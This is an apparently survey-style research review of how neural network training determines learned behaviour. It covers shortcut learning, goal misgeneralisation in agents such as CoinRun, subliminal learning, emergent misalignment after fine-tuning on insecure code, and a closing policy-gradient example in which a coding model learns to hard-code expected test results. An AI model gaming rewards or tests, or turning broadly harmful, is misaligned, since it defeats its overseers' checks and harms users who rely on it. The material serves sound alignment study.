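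The models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the training data, but spent different amounts of time in each. In small models, sorted text gave less noisy gradients than shuffled text, and sorting by verb variety improved accuracy. Reversing the order removed much of that improvement. The differences in training stability were smaller in models with 410 million weights. Sorting also changed when the models saw each source, such as code or medical abstracts, so the effects aren't necessarily due to the difficulty of the language.

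In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested more drastic changes of order. They first trained small image networks on images with either correct or random labels, then trained both groups mainly on correct labels. The early random labels did lasting damage in narrow networks, even though these networks were large enough to learn the correct labels well. The damage almost disappeared in wide networks, which also reused fewer of the units that had been most active on the early data.

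Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of training used either English or something else, such as code or Finnish, and the second half was mostly English. Models that started with something else ended with a higher loss on English at all three sizes. The largest models also had more data to learn, though, so they weren't larger relative to their task.

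The models that started with English saw more English in total, which may explain some of this gap, rather than the order. Harwani and Zheng say each half was largely long enough for training to converge, so the extra English is less likely to explain the whole gap. In the billion-weight models, they also reduced the gap by replacing 30% of the updates with updates on a small sample of the later English data.

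### How path-dependent is training?

These experiments give partial answers to Hebbar and Hubinger's eight questions about path dependence. The first is whether runs with different seeds produce the same model. They usually do if "the same" means similar loss or average accuracy. The models differ more in individual answers and on rare words, and they can differ greatly after fine-tuning on data that two rules fit about equally well.

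The second question is whether a model's properties halfway through training persist to the end. In the language-model runs, many answers changed late. At step 10,000 of 143,000, a model's answers agreed with its final answers at a κ of about 0.5, roughly the level of agreement between two finished models with different seeds. The answers gradually settled after that.

Whether the effect of an early intervention lasts depends on the rest of the training setup. The effect of large starting weights lasted through 5,000 passes of SGD with a low learning rate, but a higher learning rate with enough weight decay removed it. The effect of swapping two small updates faded within a few steps. Training on different data for half the run had a lasting effect on language models that were small relative to their data.

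Small changes in setup had little effect on tuned training recipes but more on fragile ones. In Das and colleagues' deeper ResNets, large starting weights increasingly prevented SGD from fitting even the training data. For language models, changing the order of the training data could reverse the result of a close comparison without changing the loss much.

Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuned models fall into distinct groups. In the 50 pretraining runs, accuracy showed only a main group and two outliers, but it could easily miss groups that differ on out-of-distribution data. There is less evidence about whether models can move between groups later in training.

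Most of the evidence on early circuits is about when they form, not whether they survive. Work cited by van der Wal and colleagues found that several known circuits appear at about the same stage in models of different sizes. This makes their timing fairly predictable, but it doesn't show that the same circuits still control the model's behaviour at the end of training.

For some linear models, a closed-form formula predicts which of several equally good solutions training will reach, without simulating the run. Approximate formulas also exist for the effect of swapping a few SGD steps. Nobody has a comparable formula for a full run of AdamW on a language model.

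## Training experiments in which a proxy fits as well as the intended rule

When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, some models relied on a shortcut that fitted the training data about as well as the intended rule did. Researchers can also create this situation on purpose by training a network on data for which an intended rule and a proxy always or nearly always agree. They then test the network on inputs for which the two rules give different answers.

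*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on data like its training data but fails elsewhere. If we could predict which rule a network will learn, we could predict part of its behaviour on data unlike its training data.

### Two features that predict the same label

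Suppose the earlier model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained with squared error on one example whose features are 3 and 1 and whose target is 1. The first feature is a proxy and the second is the intended one. Each weight's update is proportional to its input, so w₁ changes three times as much as w₂ at each step. The model then multiplies w₁ by an input that is also three times as large, so the proxy's contribution to the output grows nine times as fast.

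Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights (w₁, w₂) = (0.3, 0.1), the zero-loss solution nearest the start. On the training input, the proxy contributes 0.9 to the output and the intended feature contributes 0.1. On the test input (3, −1), where the features conflict, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model follows the proxy. Without the proxy, w₂ would have grown to 1. It stopped at 0.1 because updates shrink with the remaining error, and the growth of w₁ removed most of that error.

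Adding one kind of contrary example, (3, −1) with target −1, removes the ambiguity, because only the weights (0, 1) then fit all the training data. But gradient descent can take a long time to reach those weights if contrary examples are rare. When they make up 1% of the data, the weights first move close to (0.3, 0.1), where the average loss is 97% lower than at the start. The remaining error then shrinks about 280 times more slowly than the initial error did. With 10% contrary examples, it shrinks about 29 times more slowly. Stopping training once the loss looks low would therefore produce a model that follows the proxy, even though the proxy doesn't fit all the data.

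### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a similar effect, in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. The two-weight model fits this definition because the intended feature's contribution to the output, 1/(a² + 1), falls as the proxy's size a grows. The contribution is 0.5 for a = 1, 0.1 for a = 3 and about 0.01 for a = 10.

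Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation also occurs with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. They assumed a network in the lazy regime, two classes, and two weakly coupled features of different strength.

The researchers illustrated the effect with a ReLU network that had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes. The network ignored the vertical coordinate and put its boundary very close to the points. Training longer, adding weight decay or switching to Adam did not bring back the curved boundary.

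Another experiment used coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%. By itself, this result is weak evidence for starvation, because colour was the better predictor in training.

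Spectral decoupling, a remedy proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues, provides better evidence. It penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so the easy feature can't drive the loss almost to zero. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. Tests on blank coloured images confirmed that the network still used colour, but it had also learned the shapes, which outweighed colour when both were present. So the training data contained enough information to learn the shapes, and ordinary training had made little use of it. However, the researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test data, which someone who didn't know how the proxy would fail couldn't do.

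### Simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs if it uses only that feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

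One of their datasets had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on accuracy, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. Another network behaved the same way with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

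In one experiment, four standard image networks trained on images that showed either a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. The networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

Networks sometimes used the simple feature even when it fitted worse. In one dataset, the simple feature carried no information about 10% of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could get at most 95% right, while every complex feature predicted every label. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and reached a test accuracy of 94% to 95%. Their training accuracy was above 98%, presumably because they had memorised many of the uninformative examples. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't solve the problem.

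These datasets are artificial, and counting straight pieces works only when the experimenter already knows the features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly synthetic data because it lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They propose a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

### Features that are easy to extract

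*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the two-weight example, both features are equally predictive, but the first is more available because it is larger.

In one experiment, networks were trained on synthetic data with two features whose scales were varied: a core feature that predicted 90% of labels and a less predictive shortcut. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and predicted 85% of labels, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units.

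Linear models had little bias in these experiments, unlike the model in the two-weight example, because the training data differed. Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 examples in which the two features varied partly independently, so the data determined both weights, and a feature's scale made no difference to the best solution. A single training input, as in the two-weight example, leaves one direction in weight space undetermined, so scale affects where gradient descent ends up. Hermann and colleagues also proved that linear networks are unbiased, but their proof concerns whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function, not how much the feature contributes to an answer.

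For wide two-layer ReLU networks, they derived that the feature with the larger product of scale and separation between the classes has more influence, so a large enough scale can make up for lower predictivity. The calculation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of influence. The result therefore gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size.

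Size also affected which features networks used in images. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a ResNet relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was somewhat less predictive. In photographs of birds, networks relied too heavily on the background. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on images where the bird and the background indicated different labels. This is useful evidence for prediction because the experimenters changed a feature's availability and the networks' reliance on it changed in the expected direction.

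### Agents that ignore the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind with an agent used CoinRun, a simple video game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed it to test how well agents cope with new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore describe the same behaviour in every level.

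In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal.

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure by itself, because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it learned to avoid monsters and lava.

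The agent could have learned either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, since both goals fit this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. It also had a second trained output, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two outputs had learned different proxies.

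Agents also learned proxies in other environments. A mouse trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a third game, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when keys later outnumbered chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across seeds, so one could have predicted the other runs well from a single trial run.

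### How many exceptions are enough

Varying the coin's position during training can prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. The failure was harder to prevent in the maze, where the mouse still used location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

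Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training levels where the proxy fails may not be enough to stop an agent from learning it. If each level is worth at most one point, and the proxy leads to the wrong behaviour in a fraction α of training levels, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most α points on average. Training that stops within ε points of the best possible average score could therefore return this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it assumes nothing about which near-optimal agent training will find.

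They trained agents in three grid worlds similar to Langosco and colleagues' mazes and chests, varying the proportion of exceptional levels. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until about 10% of the levels were exceptional. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this, and training substantially longer helped slightly. Together with the 2% figure for CoinRun, these results suggest that the proportion needed depends heavily on the environment.

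Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing the proxy in advance. During training, a second program more often chooses levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret on exceptional levels, so it trains on them more often. They proved that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret can't do much worse than the best possible agent, whatever mixture of those levels it meets later.

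In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were exceptional. The strongest version worked in all three environments at every non-zero proportion tested, down to 0.001%, but it needed a program to calculate the best achievable score exactly. When the researchers had to estimate that score from the agent's play, one version did worse than ordinary training in the chest environment. Agents there rarely opened enough chests to reveal how high the score could be. The method also requires that training can include exceptional levels and that their rewards are correct.

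### When the objective mixes means with ends

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since only the coin earned points. When the reward is itself a proxy, the problem is goal misspecification, and exploiting such a reward is usually called reward hacking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation can occur together.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse an objective that gives some reward for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself. Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. Once it leaves, it loses 1 point at a stepping stone, gains M points at the goal, and returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay at the stepping stone, losing another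 point at every time step.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average. Now suppose the designers mistakenly reward the stepping stone with 5 points instead of −1:

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

The best policy under the mistaken reward is the worst under the true reward. Any mistaken reward above about 1 point for the stepping stone would have the same effect, even though the goal is worth 100.

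More generally, let r be the true reward for a state and V its value, which measures the future reward that a good policy can expect from there. Marklund and colleagues consider mistaken rewards that are, apart from shifts and rescaling, a mixture:

(1 − β)r + βV

They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the best policy under the mistaken reward stays at the stepping stone if M is large enough and ε small enough. This happens because, in this environment, the agent can't return to the goal often and can easily stay in a state that is valuable only as a means.

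Such mixtures can arise when developers learn a reward function from human choices. People comparing two short stretches of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. If the learning method assumes that they are judging only the reward so far, the learned reward will include how promising the final position is. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from comparisons of single steps, one common method learns V itself, up to a constant.

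Marklund and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The theorems about the three-state example concern the best policies rather than training runs, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful, and they cite a method by Ng, Harada and Russell for adding such rewards without changing which policies are better.

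### Which proxies could have been foretold

Someone who looked at the CoinRun levels could have noticed that the coin never moved. That would have revealed the ambiguity, but predicting which rule the agent would learn required more information. The information needed differs between the experiments:

| Proxy | What would have pointed to it before training |
|---|---|
| Larger feature in the two-weight model | The update rule, starting weights and training input, which determine the answer exactly |
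| Digit above a photograph | The data and a measure of how simple each feature is |
| Larger coloured shape | The data and the sizes of the shapes |
| Moving right in CoinRun | The levels and a guess that direction is easier to learn than the coin |
| Yellow gem instead of red line | The levels and a guess that colour matters more than shape |
| Stepping stone | The mistaken reward and the structure of the environment |

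Measurements taken before training could replace some of these guesses. According to Hermann and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared pairs of equally predictive image features and found that the trained network typically favoured the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from the untrained network. Using such measurements requires knowing which features to compare, and a list of candidates can easily miss one. In CoinRun, "move right" and "reach the wall" looked like the same goal until the agent met a wall it could pass through.

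People have made correct predictions without such measurements. Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests environment in 2019 as a simple demonstration of this type of failure, and Langosco and colleagues later observed the failure there. But researchers choose environments in which they expect a proxy to cause trouble, so a few successes don't show how reliable such predictions are. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the mouse kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was no longer always there.

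The stepping stone is the only case in the table that can be analyzed without information about the update rule or the network. The mistaken reward and a map of the environment are enough to calculate that staying there earns the most reward. Whether a particular training run finds that policy still depends on what the agent tries.

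## What one gradient step predicts about fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers makes those answers more likely. It also changes the model's answers to questions that aren't in the examples. A simple formula gives these side effects for one small step, and some predictions about whole fine-tuning runs build on it.

### How training on one example changes another answer

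The neural tangent kernel gives the effect of one training step on the output for another input, and the same reasoning gives the effect on the loss. If g_u is the gradient of the loss on a training example u, and g_o the gradient of the loss on some other example o, a step on u changes the loss on o by about

ΔL_o ≈ −η g_o · g_u

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on u also lowers the loss on o. If they point in opposing directions, training on u raises the loss on o, and if they are perpendicular, it has no first-order effect. For example, with g_u = (2, 1), g_o = (1, −1) and η = 0.01, the loss on o falls by about 0.01. With g_o = (1, −2) instead, the loss on o stays the same to first order.

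Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out the corresponding formula for a language model's probabilities. The model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. One step on u then changes the log-probabilities on o by about −ηAKG:

- G is the model's predicted probabilities on u minus the target, so it shrinks as the model learns the example.
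- K is the neural tangent kernel for u and o.
- A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, given that the probabilities must add up to 1.

K is the hard part to guess because it depends on the model's gradients as well as the text of the two examples. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one response written by ChatGPT strongly affected other ChatGPT responses, even when their meanings differed.

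They tested the analysis on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights. Training on an answer should raise the probability of similar answers at first. As G shrinks, this effect weakens, and the training answer's growing share of the probability pushes the others down. The probability of rephrased training answers did rise and then fall, while the probability of random strings of words fell throughout.

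The model also became more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) after fine-tuning.

### How close fine-tuning is to linear

The one-step formula describes a whole run only if the gradients stay nearly constant. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can be treated with this linear approximation, and notes that several earlier studies used the approximation without measuring how closely real fine-tuning follows it.

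*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports the approximation error for two simple tasks. It was between 0.0065 and 0.018 for two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and at most 0.0015 for two with 13 and 34 billion. These errors are small, but the tasks were narrow. Sweeney's forecasts of which data order is better rely on a similar local approximation, and they were much less accurate after 50 steps per source than after one. Ren and Sutherland need only the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable.

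*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the first-order formula wrongly predicts that fine-tuning will have little effect on a model's safety. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, even if the first gradient is perpendicular to the directions in weight space that matter most for safety.

A model with two weights shows how. Let s be a weight that matters for safety, with damage ½λs², and let x be a weight that the new task needs to change. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

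½(x − 1)² + cxs

The slope for s is cx, which is zero at the start, so the first-order formula predicts no damage. But x soon grows at a rate of about 1. After a short time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), x ≈ t and s ≈ −½ct². The damage is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling t multiplies it by 16 as long as t stays small.

Springer and colleagues proved a general version of this fourth-power law. It holds only early in training, and the main proof assumes that the original model meets its safety objectives perfectly. Their experiments tested a simpler quantity, the overlap between the weight changes and the safety-relevant directions. In full fine-tuning of two small models, this overlap mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones. It did not clearly separate them with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the original weights. Calculating the overlap also requires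 the weight changes from a finished run, so it can't predict that run's outcome in advance.

### Lowering the probability of an unlikely answer

Some training methods lower the probability of bad answers as well as raising that of good ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss falls as the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one increases relative to the original model. Researchers had noticed that the probability of both answers often falls during DPO, but this doesn't show which other answers become more likely.

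Ren and Sutherland's answer follows from the softmax. Suppose a model can give four answers, and each logit can change independently. A gradient step that lowers the probability of answer D changes the logits by η(p − e), where p is the list of current probabilities and e is 1 for D and 0 for the others. So every other logit rises in proportion to that answer's current probability. With η = 1:

| Answer | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
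|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

D's probability could fall by only one percentage point, yet A's rose by ten, mostly because B and C became less likely. To first order, an answer becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average, which here is 0.53. The logit of A rises by 0.7 and that of B by only 0.2. A step against A, by contrast, makes all the other answers more likely.

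Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved for logistic regression that the rejected answer becomes less likely and the most likely of the remaining answers becomes more likely. The other answers tend to become less likely, but this isn't guaranteed. In a real language model, the kernel and the many tokens in each answer make the effect more complicated.

DPO often uses answers that people or other models wrote in advance, to which the model being trained may assign low probability. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments with such data, the log-probability of nearly every response they tracked fell. The exception was the response built from the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

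The analysis also led to a remedy that looks odd at first, training on the rejected answers before DPO so that they are no longer so unlikely. Before DPO, a ChatGPT judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them in 69% and Claude in 60%. This is better evidence for the theory than the falling probabilities alone, because there would be little reason to try the remedy without the theory.

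Later work found the effect in other settings but explained it differently. For models that handle images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to large gradients from rejected answers that were already easy to reject. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to errors that grow rapidly along directions of high curvature. Both explanations are compatible with the four-answer example.

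### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect that Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 and named subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the experimenter gives a teacher model a trait, for example by prompting it to love cats, and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. A student model trains on those sequences and then answers questions about animals. The student can acquire the teacher's preference even after filtering has removed explicit references to the animal.

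Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this when the two models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher has taken one small step d from the shared starting point. For any input, let J be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

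Δ = ηJᵀJd

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's step is

d · Δ = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, whatever the input is about. So if the teacher took its step to lower some loss, such as the loss on questions about cats, then to first order the student's step won't raise that loss and will usually lower it.

Suppose a teacher and a student both use the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and start with weights (0, 0). The teacher's weights then change to (1, 0). The student trains to match the teacher on the input (1, 2) alone, and its weights end at (0.2, 0.4). Its output on the input (1, 0), which was not in its training data, rises from 0 to 0.2.

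The argument does not apply if the starting weights differ, because the same change in weights can then have different effects in the two networks. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between independently initialised models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher behaves almost like a random network when it generates the numbers, so only a student with similar internal structures can recover the trait. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments.

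More recent results show that shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of Pythia models with 160 million weights. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much its probability had risen:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
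|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The theorem gives conditions under which transfer should happen but doesn't rule it out in other cases, so these results don't contradict it. But shared starting weights mattered less in another family of models, OLMo, where the median rise was 2.1 points for pairs that shared only their starting weights and 3.4 points for pairs that shared only their training text.

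Part of the signal seems to be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies. Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, but OLMo students showed only 5% to 36%.

The theorem also gives only the direction in which the student moves, not how strongly a trait will appear. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated the preference either at the start or at the end. The two groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents that stated it at the start passed on much less of the bias to their students. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes developed a preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite rather than for the favourite itself.

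### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

Forecasting how ordinary training data will affect a particular trait requires knowing how that data interacts with the model's features. In 2025, a team led by Runjin Chen proposed doing this with persona vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team compared how far the training answers and the model's own answers to the same questions lay along a trait's direction, and used the difference to forecast how fine-tuning would change that trait.

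In a related test, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) recorded the internal activity that questions produced in models before fine-tuning, then fitted a linear model to predict how harmless the answers to each question would be afterwards. The linear model explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fitting it required scores from the fine-tuned model on some of the questions, so the earlier activity contains useful information, but the predictions weren't made entirely in advance.

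They also found that fine-tuning changed the internal activity on training questions and on unrelated test questions in similar directions. On one measure, the changes were more similar for test questions whose activity had overlapped more with that of the training questions before fine-tuning. This is roughly what we would expect from the first-order formula if overlap in activity reflects overlap in gradients.

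### Emergent misalignment

Also in 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that had already had safety training and fine-tuned them on code with security flaws. The models sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and to remarks such as "I am bored". This became known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning, occurs where both the question and the answer are outside the training topic, and isn't just a loss of ability.

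Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets. How often it occurs is disputed:

- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.
- Zhang and colleagues produced it in models with 32 billion weights.
- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports it in all four of the models it tested, after fine-tuning on each of three datasets. One of the four had been pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI, which gave it no meaningful resistance.

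The rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, so these results don't necessarily conflict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also shows that models with the same score on a standard set of eight questions can be misaligned in different ways.

Controls show that harmful content isn't the only cause of misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was mostly due to a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

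As in the proxy experiments, at least two rules fit the training data in these experiments. A model can learn to write insecure code, or it can learn to be harmful in general. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is more efficient and stable than the narrow one. Other researchers describe the change as a shift towards a "toxic" persona learned from human text, or as the loss of earlier safety training. These accounts overlap and are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone.

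It's also unclear how easily training can avoid the general solution. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell, and that changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce clearly less misaligned models at the same loss. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. Both findings could be true if the loss keeps falling after task performance has levelled off.

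### Why the one-step formula gave no warning

The squeezing effect depends on the softmax and the model's current probabilities, and the subliminal learning theorem depends on a shared starting point. Neither requires knowing what the model's features represent. To predict emergent misalignment from the first-order formula, a researcher would have needed to know the overlap between the gradient for an insecure program and the gradient for a harmful reply to a bored user. That overlap can't be determined from the training data alone, and the two texts have little in common on the surface. Someone with access to the weights could have calculated it, but only after thinking to test that kind of reply. Even then, the first-order prediction might not have held for a full training run.

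### Forecasting misalignment from earlier runs

Forecasters can also learn from the outcomes of earlier fine-tuning runs. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The test cases used datasets and stronger models that the forecaster hadn't seen, and the failure increased in about 22% of them.

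Each forecaster's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased as riskier than one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models that read samples of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448. So even these models couldn't reliably tell from reading the data whether training on it would increase the failure.

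The best forecaster scored 0.801. It used a language model to rate how strongly and how broadly the dataset encouraged bad behaviour, then used a fitted formula to combine these ratings with how often each failure had appeared in earlier runs and how often the target model already showed it. Almost all of its predictive power came from the breadth rating. The forecaster used no gradients or internal activity, so a record of past runs can partly substitute for them. A language model given the same four numbers without the formula ranked the cases nearly as well (0.785) but gave less accurate probabilities.

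The benchmark covers only datasets of 1,000 examples and measures behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecaster's ratings to remove risky examples from real training data, models usually did better on those questions. In longer simulated conversations with one model, the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. The benchmark also supplies the list of failures to look for, so it doesn't test whether a forecaster could have predicted emergent misalignment before anyone observed it.

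## What reward does in the update and what models trained on it learn

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, whereas fine-tuning on examples requires someone to supply them. A scoring method gives each answer a number called the reward, and the update makes answers with high reward more likely. People disagree about whether a model trained this way will learn to pursue reward itself or only the things that earned it during training.

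### The policy-gradient step

A policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation x is the prompt and the action a is an answer. Write π(a | x) for the answer's probability and R for its reward. The basic policy-gradient update, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, is

Δθ = η R ∇log π(a | x)

The change in the weights is the learning rate times the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common later version, also limits how far each update moves the policy.

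With R = 1, the update is the same as one fine-tuning step on the model's own answer. A larger reward makes the step longer, and a negative reward reverses it. Everything else about the step depends on the prompt, the answer and the current weights. The side effects on other answers follow the first-order formula for fine-tuning.

Suppose a coding model can either try to solve a problem, which earns 0.5 because its code passes half the tests, or hard-code the expected test results, which earns 1. A single weight θ sets the probability of hard-coding, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p for hard-coding and −p for solving:

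| Sampled action | How often | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code | p | +η(1 − p) |
| Solve | 1 − p | −0.5ηp |

The average change is 0.5ηp(1 − p), or more generally ηp(1 − p) times the difference in reward. This is positive, so training moves towards hard-coding on average. But every time the model samples "solve", hard-coding becomes slightly less likely, even though it would earn twice as much. If p starts at 1%, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 samples contain no hard-coding.

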